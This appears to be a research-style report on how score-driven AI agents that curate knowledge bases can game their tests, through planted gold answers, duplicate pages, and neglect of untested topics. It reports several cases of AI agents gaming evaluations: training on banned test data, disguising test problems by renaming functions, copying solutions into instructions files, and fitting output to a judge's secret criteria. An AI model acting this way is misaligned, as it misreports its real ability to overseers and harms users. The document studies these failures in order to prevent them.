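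Some of the matches may be coincidental, because gold answers in three of the four datasets average only two or three words. However, the dataset with the longest answers, about 21 words on average, had the highest leakage rate, which is the opposite of what coincidence would produce.

The prompt for revising questions included an instruction to leave out answer-related information, but the prompt for first drafts, which made up about 60% of the rounds, did not. The result therefore doesn't show that the model broke an explicit rule half the time. If anything, this makes the result more relevant to curation, because a model may start copying gold answers without repeated feedback, just from having them in view while it writes.

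Questions written with the answers in view may keep some of that advantage even after copied text is removed. Filtered questions written with access to the gold answers beat questions based on experts' work by 18.6 points on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added facts. Sharif and colleagues then trained small models on such questions and had them write new ones without any gold answers, which beat the expert-based questions by only 1.4 points. They argue that the skill would not have transferred if the filtered questions had depended on hidden answers. Some skill did transfer, since the small models' questions had scored about nine or ten points lower before training. But most of the original lead disappeared, and the data can't separate the effect of using smaller models from the effect of losing hints that pointed towards the answer without quoting it.

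The FeedQ filter would not work for a knowledge base. It can safely remove every match because a question should never contain its own answer, but help articles are supposed to contain answers, so removing every match with the gold answers would delete good pages along with planted ones. WriteBack-RAG instead withholds gold answers from the model that writes the text.

Explicit rules against copying help only partly. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten hours to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The agents had to find or write their own training data, much as a curating agent has to find or write documents. Their instructions prohibited training on test questions or answers. When Rank and colleagues extended the experiment to more agents, a language model that audited the runs raised 23 flags for contaminated data across five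 agents.

The methods ranged from blatant to subtle. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times, and a comment in its code gave overfitting as the purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 put test problems into a script for supposedly synthetic data, and in one case it renamed the functions, which disguised their origin. For a health benchmark, Kimi K2.5 extracted the themes and marking criteria from the evaluation files and wrote training data to match them without copying any questions, which is close to writing sentences to suit the judge.

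Claude Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and also the best average result. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts, but the evidence is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. It seems clear that most agents knew the rule and some still broke it. Planting an answer in a knowledge base is also easier than getting a small model to memorise it, because the knowledge base needs only one page, while the model may need to see the test item many times.

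Agents can also plant answers in their own instructions. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, report that ForgeCode's agent repeatedly copied solutions from the internet into its instructions file. They changed the scores for those trials to 0.

That agent found its answers online, so keeping the gold answers out of the prompt is not always enough. *Glasseek* (2026) describes other search agents that found benchmark answers on the web, some of them in records of earlier agents' attempts. Answers can also leak by accident. In an experiment described in *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), a script passed the experimenters' notes to the model, including one on which ingredient it should substitute for coconut milk. The recommended check is to search for the expected answers in all the text that the model can see. For a company, that would include comments in the test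 file and any folder that the curating agent can open.

### The Crucible experiment

Near-perfect scores don't require any false or obviously misplaced text. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Insider Knowledge* with Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations. They tested how much its scores would rise if it could see parts of the evaluation that are meant to be secret.

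The test had 19 report requests and a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi, with English translations. For each request, human assessors had read the relevant documents and written usually 10 to 20 gold facts, each as a short question with accepted answers. They had no help from a language model, which mattered because a system can often guess the facts that another language model would choose.

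Crucible first drafts its own list of facts that a good report should include. It then fetches 20 documents, extracts sentences that state those facts, and assembles them into a report in which every sentence cites its source. A judge called AutoARGUE checks whether each sentence states a gold fact and whether the cited document supports it. Crucible and the judge both ran on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The judge's decisions gave four measures:

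- the share of gold facts that the report covers;
- the number of gold facts per sentence;
- the share of sentences that contain a gold fact;
- the share of citations that support their sentence.

Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible the judge's prompts and had it discard any sentence that failed the judge's checks. Filtering by citation raised the share of supported citations by 18% to 20% relative to the ordinary system. Filtering by content raised the share of relevant sentences by 3% to 7%. The filters generally lowered the share of gold facts covered, as expected, since they only remove sentences.

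The gold facts had a larger effect. When Crucible used them in place of its own list, the share it covered rose by 44% to 59%. With both the gold facts and the judge's prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures, where 1 is perfect.

Every sentence in those reports came from a retrieved document and had a citation. The secrets only determined which sentences went in. In this respect, Crucible is more like an agent that cuts an article down to the tested facts than one that pastes in gold answers.

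Dietz and colleagues do not regard the near-perfect marks as a real achievement. They also compared two reports on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one from the ordinary system and one from the version with both secrets, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. The ordinary report had a wide range of figures on court cases and settlements, while the sentences in the other were clearer about who was involved. This was only one pair of reports, read by the people who had built the system, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But if the reports had differed in quality nearly as much as their marks did, the readers would probably have agreed.

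The citation filter did seem to help. One member of the team found the filtered citations more faithful, and Dietz and colleagues recommend the filter for future systems. This gain is plausibly real, because checking that a source supports a sentence is useful for any report and requires no knowledge of the gold facts.

Later results suggest that the automatic judge overstates the gain. In a 2025 evaluation that used the same kind of judge, citation filtering raised the share of supported citations from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a related evaluation, human annotators scored the team's versions between 0.59 and 0.80. The two evaluations are not directly comparable, but the human scores varied much more between versions than the automatic scores for the filtered versions did.

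Crucible shaped reports rather than documents. The judge reads every sentence of a report, whereas a passage planted in a document has no effect until a retriever fetches it. Omissions from a report affect only the reader who requested it, but if a curating agent trims a shared article in the same way, the omissions affect everyone who consults it for anything else.

Crucible sometimes arrived at a gold fact, such as the sum that a court ordered Roundup's owner to pay one plaintiff, without access to any of the evaluation's secrets. This is harmless in itself, since good writers also anticipate what readers will want to know. It becomes a problem when a system learns to predict the test better than it predicts its readers' needs. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, but a system could still guess the gold facts correctly.

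### When the gold answer is wrong

The planted answers discussed so far have been correct, if sometimes incomplete, but gold answers can also be wrong. When penfieldlabs audited LoCoMo, it also checked the gold answers against the conversations and found that 99 of the 1,540 (6.4%) were wrong. A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score only about 93.6%.

The auditors have a commercial interest in the subject, since Penfield discloses that they work on their own memory project. But their list of errors is public, and anyone can rerun the scripts. Spencer (2026) adds in *Ground Truth First* that an open issue in the benchmark's repository points to the same problem.

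One gold answer identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB. The speaker only calls it "this beauty", and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search term someone used to find a stock photo, and memory systems never receive that field. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the gold answer gives the date of the Sunday. A further 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong person.

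If nobody edits the memory in response to the test, errors in the gold answers just lower the best possible score and add some noise. But a curating agent that sees the gold answers can raise its score as much by storing one of these errors as by storing a fact. It can earn the mark for the Ferrari question by storing a claim with no source, and 24 more marks by recording statements under the wrong names.

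At LoCoMo's error rate, about 13 of the company's 200 gold answers would be wrong. An agent that planted all 200 would score 100% but answer only 93.5% of the test questions correctly. The errors would also be hard to remove, because restoring a correct fact would lower the score, and a loop that keeps only edits that raise the score would reject the correction.

The 13 questions account for 0.13% of user traffic, so the direct damage is small. The indirect damage may be larger, because a false sentence in a short, prominent passage can turn up in answers to related questions, and an agent that resolves contradictions might change the accurate article to match the planted one.

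Gold answers can also go out of date, and the agent is then rewarded for following the old rule. Spencer avoids these errors by first generating the facts, each with the dates between which it is true, and then writing conversations that contain them. That works for an invented world, but a company has to find out what its rules are. It can at least treat an unusually good score as a reason to check. On LoCoMo, any result well above 93.6% means the system matched wrong gold answers or the judge was too lenient.

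### Borderline cases

Whether a sentence counts as a planted answer depends on why the agent added it, so the same sentence can be a planted answer in one case and not in another.

Suppose a test question reveals that no page explains how to restore a shared folder. The agent looks up the procedure in the product's technical documentation and adds it, with the exceptions, to the article on restoring files. This is ordinary maintenance, and test questions are meant to find such gaps. If the agent copies the gold answer instead, the text is planted, even though it may be true and help some readers. The copy also inherits any mistakes or missing conditions in the gold answer. To tell the two cases apart, one can ask whether the agent would have written the same text from the question and the company's own sources, without the gold answer.

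This test leaves some room for argument. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which test items its model had failed and generated training examples to target those failures. Rank and colleagues list this as contamination, although the auditing rules allowed agents to view the test questions. An agent that repairs a page after a failed question is doing something similar. How good the repair is depends largely on whether it also helps with other questions the same gap would have affected.

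An entry in a list of frequently asked questions looks exactly like the second form of planting, with a question as its heading and a short answer below, so a detector that checked only for headings phrased as questions would flag both. They differ in why they were written. The FAQ entry exists because many users ask the question, and the planted entry exists because the question is on the test. If a question makes up 3% of traffic and the system has been getting it wrong, a correct entry raises usefulness by three points. For an average question from the company's test set, the gain is a hundredth of a point. If a test question is also a common one, the entry should stay, provided that its content comes from the company's rules and not from the gold answer.

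Stored answers are the hardest case, because some systems create them on purpose. Wen and Ku instructed the agent in their wiki system that a repeated question must lead to an existing stored answer. The agent can save an answer as a new wiki page. In their test of four questions, the first used 12,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure a model's work. A follow-up that repeated part of it used 3,000. The only exact repeat came after a restart and used 28,000, because the system judged its wiki insufficient and searched the web. It saved what it found, and the next question used 4,000. The rule evidently did not work every time, and four questions are too few to show how much storing answers usually reduces token use.

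Some systems save an agent's answers as new pages in the knowledge base. These pages are not planted answers, since the agent wrote them without seeing any gold answer, and they can be useful to people who ask the same thing again. But if a company runs its fixed question set through such a system, the first run leaves a page for many of the test questions. On the second run, the retriever finds those pages, and the test no longer measures how well the rest of the knowledge base supports an answer. If the curation loop also discards pages that lower the score and keeps those that raise it, the knowledge base will gradually fill with stored answers to test questions. The company can avoid this by switching off answer storage whenever it runs the test.

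## Duplicate content on tested topics

An agent that never sees a gold answer still has a reason to repeat what the knowledge base already contains. Suppose the company's article on deleted files reaches the top five results for 60% of the ways people might word a question about them. If a second article gives the same facts in other words and succeeds independently of the first, at least one of the two appears for 84% of wordings. A third article raises this to 94%. Real copies share vocabulary and tend to miss the same wordings, so the gain is smaller, but each extra test question that passes still adds half a point.

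Removing a duplicate article usually leaves the score unchanged, so a loop that keeps only edits that raise the score rejects the deletion. If a test question depends on the duplicate, the score falls. The agent can therefore add copies but hardly ever remove them. Some published designs, such as WriteBack-RAG with its add-only index, have no step for removing duplicates.

People respond to targets in a similar way. In Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), support staff write and improve articles as they solve customers' cases. *Technique 7.2* in the Consortium for Service Innovation's official KCS guide describes organisations that told every employee to write five articles a week. Staff could meet the target, but they created invalid and duplicate articles, and the knowledge base got much worse. According to *Technique 7.3*, managers who set a target of ten articles a month get ten, often written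 in the last few days.

The guide illustrates the problem with an employee called Kim, who appears to use the knowledge base heavily because she attaches an article to most of the cases she closes. However, she wrote most of those articles herself, many are duplicates, and her colleagues rarely use them. The guide adds that so many new articles could be right if Kim is supporting a new product.

This is practitioners' experience without supporting counts, and a curating agent is rewarded for correct answers rather than pages. Still, Kim's figure has the same weakness as the score, because she can raise it by writing the article it counts. The consortium advises watching such figures without setting targets for them, and its *402 Purpose Behind the Practices* tells staff to create articles "only when necessary".

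### Which copies are a problem

Not every repeated fact is waste.

| Kind of repetition | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same article in two folders | Keep one |
| Near copy | Two articles with the same restore steps in different words | Merge them |
| Summary beside its source | A short page of deadlines, taken from the long article | Keep it if it links to the source and changes with it |
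| Pages for different audiences | Restore steps for customers and for administrators | Keep both |

Exact copies are easy to find by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) describes an agent memory that does this first. If no stored item matches, it finds the most similar one, and a language model decides whether to skip the new text, replace the old text or merge the two. Similarity alone would be a poor guide. For example, *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model write an encyclopedia, needs to merge "Germany" with "Deutschland" but keep Apple the company separate from the fruit.

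Rewording hides copies from simple checks. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used copies of 200 news articles to test a detector that compares five-word sequences. The detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. A second test, which checks how many names in the later article are missing from the earlier one, identified most rewrites but only 17% of real articles that derived from the same source. A curating agent's copies are likely to be rewrites, so a company that searches only for shared wording will miss most of them.

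### How copies crowd out other pages

Suppose a customer asks, "Can I restore a file that a former employee deleted?" A full answer needs both the article on restoring files and the one on closed accounts. Suppose also that each article is one passage and the system fetches five passages. The agent has written four near copies of the restore article to suit differently worded test questions.

| Rank | Before the copies | After the copies |
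|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restoring files | Near copy A |
| 2 | Closed accounts | Restoring files |
| 3 | Shared folders | Near copy B |
| 4 | Storage limits | Near copy C |
| 5 | Account roles | Near copy D |
| 6 | not fetched | Closed accounts (not fetched) |

The answering model's context now contains the restore steps five times and nothing about what happens to a closed account. This won't lower the test score if every test question needs only one article.

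The loss can exceed the gain from copying. Suppose a tenth of the other questions on the 25 tested topics need a second article, and crowding makes half of the previously correct answers to those questions wrong. Usefulness then drops by 0.58 × 10% × 60% × 50% ≈ 1.7 points, more than twice the 0.7 points that users gained when the agent planted 70 correct answers.

In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) measured how well retrievers work on repetitive collections. They wrote questions that required one to four facts and counted a success only if the top ten passages contained all of them. On the annual reports of six technology companies, a strong retriever succeeded on 90.1% of one-fact questions but only 8.5% of four-fact questions. On Wikipedia passages, where hardly any fact appears twice, it succeeded on 66.4% of four-fact questions. Cho and Lee attribute the gap to near-duplicates, which lead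 the retriever to fetch the same facts again instead of the missing ones.

Nobody added copies in this experiment, and annual reports differ from Wikipedia in many other ways. Some of the results also favour repetition. Among the three specialist collections, US federal law had the smallest share of repeated facts (25%) but the most similar passages, and retrieval was worst there, at 41% over all question lengths. Patents had twice the share of repeated facts but the least similar passages, and retrieval reached 63%. Cho and Lee infer that similar passages make it harder to retrieve the right one, whereas a repeated fact can provide a second route to the evidence. A reworded copy repeats a fact and adds a similar passage, so it helps with a question about that fact alone but hinders retrieval when the question also needs other evidence.

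Letting the model search several times helps only if the system combines the results well. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage by adding 1/(c + r) for every search that returns it at rank r. *DetouR* (2026) tested this with c = 59 and ten results per search. With these settings, a passage ranked first in one search scores 1/60 ≈ 0.017, while a passage ranked last in two searches scores 2/69 ≈ 0.029, so any passage returned by two searches ranks above any passage returned by only one. After the first few searches, needed passages dropped out of the combined results faster than further searches added new ones. Five similar pages on a tested topic would make this worse, since a slightly reworded search is likely to return all of them again.

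### What repetition does to the answer

Copies might still be worth their slots if they helped the model answer correctly. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,900 questions about fictional events, whose answers no model could already know. They gave four small models one to five documents, each sufficient to answer the question. The extra documents were exact copies, machine paraphrases, or documents on the same event in different genres, such as news stories and blog posts.

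A model with eight billion parameters reached 72.6% accuracy with one document, 72.1% with five exact copies, 71.6% with five paraphrases, and 87.8% with five genres. The other models showed much the same pattern, although the benefit of variety shrank from 24 points for the smallest model to 11 for the largest.

Ross and colleagues credit variety itself, but the reason may simply be that a set of five genres always includes an encyclopedia-style document, which was much easier to answer from than a social media post. In a larger set of 2,756 questions, 551 came with a single encyclopedia-style document, and the same model answered 84.6% of those correctly. One clearly written article may therefore do nearly as well as five documents in different genres, and better than five copies of a muddled one.

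Repetition has more effect when a model has to decide whether something is true. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, reported by invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of these claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets |
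|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so their acceptance depended on the reports rather than on whether the claims were true.

A company's pages all come from the company, so the single-outlet column is probably the closest match. In that column, only phi4's acceptance rate clearly rose. Rewording may matter more, since Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that appeared in three wordings. Its acceptance fell to 36% when a note identified the reports as rewrites of one story, and to zero when identical copies carried a similar note. Newer models are much more capable than these four and may handle copies better, but they still can't discount a page without information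 about where it came from.

The agent's copies may also rank above the articles they repeat. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections that pair human passages with machine-written versions. The five retrievers trained on passages labelled as relevant to a query favoured the machine versions in almost every case. Results for general-purpose embedding models were mixed. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes earlier work that also found mixed results for keyword methods.

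Training seems to cause much of this preference for machine text. When Huang and colleagues trained three other retrievers on labelled passages, all three shifted towards machine text, probably because passages labelled relevant tend to be more fluent and specific than the rest, as does machine text.

In a knowledge base that mixes human and agent writing, an agent's paraphrase could outrank the expert's article and be slightly worse to answer from. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, all four models scored 2 to 6 points lower with a single paraphrase than with the original, even though the paraphrasing model was told to preserve everything. This displacement can't happen in a wiki written entirely by an agent, because it contains no human text.

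### When the facts change

Duplicate pages can contradict each other after an update. Suppose six pages state that paid customers have 60 days to restore a file, and the company extends the period to 90. If the agent updates only four of the pages, the other two will still say 60.

If the system fetches one of the six pages at random, a third of customers get the old answer. With k = 5 and all slots filled from these pages, every prompt contains at least one old page, and two-thirds of prompts contain two. Each prompt then includes both 60 and 90 days, and the model's answer may depend on which page ranks first.

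Such misses become more likely with each copy. An agent that finds each affected page with 90% probability will update all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The misses may also not be random, because if the company corrects the gold answers, the agent has most reason to fix the pages that the test questions retrieve. Customers who word the question differently could then get the old rule while the score stays perfect.

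*Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives an example from construction. An engineer asks what grade of concrete a station requires, and the search returns the original contract and two later documents because all three match the question equally well. The original specifies Grade 25, but the correct answer is now Grade 40. The paper describes a wrong or conflicting answer as practically guaranteed. That seems too strong, because a capable model can prefer the latest document if the passages include dates, although pages in a company wiki often don't include them.

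Repetition could also lead a model to favour the outdated version. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that models prefer some kinds of source when documents conflict, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse the preference. If the agent updates one page and leaves five unchanged, the old rule appears five times and the new one only once.

Version control solves only part of the duplication problem. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that lets agents retrieve only the published version of a document, which keeps archived drafts out of the results. But six separate pages on one rule would all count as published, so agents could still retrieve all of them.

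### Limiting growth

If score-driven editing adds text that users don't need, limiting growth should do little harm. The closest test of this again uses skills agents write for themselves. In *SKILLEVOREG*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first had SkillOpt, one of the methods Piao and colleagues compared, revise a spreadsheet skill for eight rounds. The skill grew to almost 24 times its original length. Between rounds 4 and 8, accuracy rose from 54% to 62% on familiar kinds of workbook but fell from 47% to 38% on workbooks with a different structure. This was one run with 40 tasks of each kind, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

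The proposed remedy, SkillEvoReg, has three parts. First, it hides some of the skill while the agent writes an update, so that the update depends less on the exact wording of existing rules. When an update adds a lot of text, an editor may merge, rewrite or delete the new rules together with related old ones. Finally, it tests the new skill on cases designed to reveal whether the update broke anything.

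In a separate test, agents built skill libraries from 50 tasks in each of five fields and then attempted 50 new tasks. SkillEvoReg made the library smaller in every field. Scores on the new tasks were 0.5 to 5.3 points higher in four fields and 1.4 points lower in the fifth, office work. The finance library had 17 skills instead of 28, but its text was only 8% shorter.

These results reflect all three parts together. In a spreadsheet experiment that separated them, limiting growth by itself cut the final skill from 31,700 to 13,100 characters and raised test accuracy from 47% to 55.5%.

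Consolidation also lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark, where the final skill scored 30.2% with SkillEvoReg and 36.4% without it. The longer, unconsolidated skill repeatedly advised choosing the option that a stronger result can be proved, which was the correct answer to 92 of the 217 test questions. Most of the shorter skill's late decline came from those questions. The repeated advice improved the score, but it seems to reflect knowledge of the test more than knowledge of mathematics.

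This makes it plausible that much of the text an agent adds to raise a score is unnecessary for new questions, but it doesn't show that deleting documents is safe. Unlike surplus text in a skill, an unneeded page does little harm until a search returns it, and a careless merge could lose a fact such as the 30-day limit for free plans. A penalty on edit size would also discourage new articles that users need.

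### Extra wording without extra pages

Repetition can help because people use different words for the same thing. A customer who searches for "get back a trashed document" may never find an article on restoring deleted files, at least with keyword search.

*Document Expansion by Query Prediction* (Nogueira, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called doc2query. A model predicts ten questions that each document might answer, and the system adds them to the document before indexing. On MS MARCO, a large set of real search queries, this raised the ranking score of keyword search from 18.4 to 21.5 out of 100. The score averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports 27.7 with a better question-writing model.

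Excluding very common words, about a third of the added words were new to the document. Adding only the new words raised the ranking score to 18.8, while adding only words already in the document raised it to 19.7. Some of the benefit therefore came from repetition, which increases the weight a keyword index gives to the repeated terms.

In *Doc2Query++*, Kuo, Ma and colleagues (2025) added up to 600 predicted questions per document to a finance collection. Retrieval improved up to about 100 questions per document, then got worse. Thirty questions chosen to cover all of a document's topics did better than the best result from simply adding more.

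Where the questions are stored also affects how well embedding retrievers rank documents. On the same finance collection, appending the questions to the text lowered ranking quality from 0.332 to 0.322, while storing them in a separate index that points back to the document raised it to 0.369.

Unlike an agent's copies, these questions belong to the document they describe, so a search that matches several of them can return the document only once, and a policy update requires editing only one article. The wiki pages that Ming and colleagues generate have a simpler version, a list of aliases and tags that a search can match. The agent could add "trashed" and "get back" to such a list instead of writing another article. It could also add the exact wording of the test questions, which would raise the score but help other customers only to the extent that their wording is similar.

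## Neglect of rarely asked topics

The company's score can also rise while the pages on its 75 untested topics get worse. These topics are part of the *long tail*, topics that each attract few questions but together account for a large share of them. An average untested topic attracts about 0.5% of user questions, so putting off work on any one of them looks harmless, but all 75 together attract 40%.

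In the simplest form of neglect, nobody improves the pages on topics the question set doesn't cover. Suppose no article explains how to transfer an account to a new owner, and no test question asks about it. An agent that wrote the missing article wouldn't raise the score, so the curation loop would reject the article.

Pages that nobody updates also go out of date as prices, menus and rules change. If 3% of the correct answers on untested topics become wrong each month and nobody corrects them, accuracy on those topics falls from 60% to 35% in 18 months.

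The agent can also directly harm untested topics. For example, an article on restoring database backups might rank fifth for a test question about deleted files, just ahead of the article that answers it. Deleting the backup article moves the right one into the top five, the score rises by half a point, and the loop keeps the deletion. If the deleted article was the only source of correct answers on an average untested topic, users lose 0.32 points of usefulness and gain 0.01. New pages on tested topics can have the same effect without any deletion, by pushing the backup article out of the results when customers ask about backups.

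Pages that no test question needs are safe from deletion as long as the loop keeps only edits that raise the score. They are no longer safe if the company also rewards the agent for keeping the knowledge base small.

### A higher score and a worse knowledge base

Suppose that after 18 months, accuracy has risen from 60% to 75% on the tested topics and fallen from 60% to 35% on the others. The score is 80%, a little above 75% because some edits fit the exact test questions. Usefulness is

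U = 0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 35% = 59%.

The score has risen 20 points since the start, but usefulness to users has fallen by one point. If the judge marks without error, about 5 points of this 21-point gap come from fitting the knowledge base to the test questions, and 16 come from the test's limited coverage of topics. New questions on the 25 tested topics would not reveal those 16 points.

The average also doesn't show which users are worse off. For a small office whose questions all concern untested topics, the share of correct answers fell from 60% to 35%.

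With these changes in accuracy, users benefit only if the tested topics account for more than 62.5% of all questions. The company's 25 topics account for 60%, which is just below that threshold.

### Why effort moves to what is measured

Economists know this problem from employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop activities that encourage curiosity and creative thinking in order to teach the basic skills on the test.

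In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks at some personal cost. The employer benefits from all the tasks but can reward only those it can measure. The agent puts effort into each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Suppose there are two tasks, the employer cannot measure the second at all, and the agent does not mind risk. If the agent still does some of both, the best reward per unit of effort on the measured task is

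α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much the cost of further work on one task rises with extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further work on the unmeasured task rises as the agent does more of it.

Suppose an hour's work raises accuracy by one point on either the tested or the untested topics, adding 0.6 points of usefulness if spent on the tested topics and 0.4 if spent on the untested ones. If the two kinds of work compete, with C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the best reward for the tested work is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, a third less than the 0.6 points the work adds. If they help each other, with a ratio of −0.5, the best reward rises to 0.8.

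Sometimes it is best not to reward measured performance at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If punctuality and these unmeasured qualities compete for the builder's limited attention, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured ones, a bonus for punctuality does more harm than good. This assumes the builder will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks.

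The neglect of a page is most similar to the neglect of equipment by workers paid by the piece. They may take too little care of their employer's machines because the machines' future value doesn't affect their pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of an extra dollar of sales, before their costs, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay.

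A curating agent only partly meets the conditions of this theory. Edits take it little effort, so work on tested topics need not reduce work on other topics, and C₁₂ may be close to zero. It could be negative, for instance if the agent corrects a product name throughout the knowledge base because one test question depended on it. But the two kinds of work compete if the company limits the number of edits or has an expert approve each one.

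The assumption that some work will be done without reward fails more clearly. A teacher may encourage curiosity without extra pay, and Wikipedia's volunteers write articles unpaid. The company's loop, however, discards any edit that doesn't raise the score, even if it improves an untested page. Making edits easier is therefore not enough to prevent neglect of those pages.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does better by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. A company could similarly let one agent work from the test results and have another, with no access to the score, check every page against its sources on a schedule.

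### When an omitted topic gets worse without limit

The employment model explains why an agent might ignore some topics. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) investigated when an agent will go further and deplete whatever its reward omits.

In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the robot can't raise them all indefinitely. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its reward. For the company, the attributes could be accuracy on each of the 100 topics, with the reward depending on only 25 of them.

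Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute omitted from its reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so the optimization would not have converged.

This final state may be no worse than the starting point. If the company's agent reached 100% on tested topics and 0% on the others, its usefulness would still be 60%.

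A stronger theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. The table compares those conditions with the company's situation.

| Condition | Does a curating agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| The reward never changes and omits something of value | Yes, while the company scores only the same 25 topics |
| The agent pursues the reward as far as possible | Only if the loop runs for a very long time |
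| Raising one attribute eventually means lowering another | Partly: storage is cheap, but search results and reviewers' time are limited |
| Going too far in any direction is either impossible or harmful | Roughly, since accuracy cannot exceed 100% |
| Some omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains | Not without limit, since accuracy cannot fall below 0% |

The theorem's unlimited loss therefore doesn't apply when usefulness is measured as the share of correct answers. It could come closer to applying if the company counted the harm from wrong answers, since one bad instruction can destroy a customer's data.

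The mechanism is still relevant where topics share search results, as with the article on backups. A page on parental leave hardly ever appears in a search about deleted files, so under the model, the agent has no reason to harm it. But the model also assumes that nothing changes unless the agent acts, and leave policies change on their own. Pages on topics with their own vocabulary are probably more at risk from going out of date than from the agent's edits.

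How long the optimisation runs also matters. In a recommender system example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rewarded ad revenue and engagement quality but left out content diversity and community well-being. Total utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. A company that stops its loop early might keep most of the gain, though it can't tell from the score when to stop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places this work among several proposals to reduce the risks of a badly specified objective by limiting how hard an AI system optimises it.

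### How much traffic is in the tail

Most measurements of how unevenly people's questions are spread come from keyword search logs. White, in *Unpacking the Complexities of Enterprise Search Behavior*, reports a two-year study of an oil and gas company where about 70,000 people ran over 450,000 searches a month. Stenmark (2007), in *Analysing Terms, Pairs, Triplets and Full Queries Used in Intranet Searching*, examined the internal search logs of a Swedish manufacturer with more than 80,000 employees. For the public web, The Noisy Channel's *The Long Tail of Search* (2008) gives figures from the measurement company Hitwise.

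| Source | What it counts | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| White | 30 most common searches | 14%, falling to 8% over two years |
| Stenmark | 100 most common search words | 23% to 24% |
| The Noisy Channel | 100 most common web search terms | 5.7% |
| The Noisy Channel | 10,000 most common web search terms | 18.5% |

Other estimates for company search are less extreme. A rule of thumb in CMSWire, which its author calls very arbitrary, is that the top 20 queries make up 20% of the total. Downes repeats a claim that the top 500 phrases account for at least 40% of searches on any website or intranet, which would leave up to 60% of searches outside the top 500.

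These figures probably exaggerate the tail of rarely asked topics, because they count each wording of the same question separately. In *The role of historical and contextual knowledge in enterprise search*, Lykke, Bygholm and colleagues (2022) grouped 288,363 searches at a biotechnology company into 30 subjects. Searches for colleagues made up 59.5% of the total, and the next largest subject, quality standards and procedures, made up 5.0%.

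A staff directory handles most searches for colleagues, so the other searches are more relevant to a document collection. Of these other searches, 44% fitted none of the company's subject categories, even though its information specialists kept updating them. A company that wrote its test questions from a list of known subjects would probably miss many of these searches.

### Estimating what a question set misses

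A company can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much of its traffic a sample of questions leaves out, without knowing what the missing questions are. According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Alan Turing developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to repeat them, for example where a crease made the book fall open. Turing wanted to know how likely the next sequence was to be one already used.

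For a knowledge base, the company draws n questions at random from its logs and groups those that express the same need, however people worded them. If N₁ needs appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next question concerns a need not yet in the sample is N₁/n. With 200 questions, of which 120 concern needs seen only once,

N₁/n = 120/200 = 60%.

This works because each of the 200 questions can be treated in turn as if it had arrived last. Its need would have been new exactly when none of the other 199 questions shared it. That is true of 120 questions, so the last question would have brought a new need in 60% of cases.

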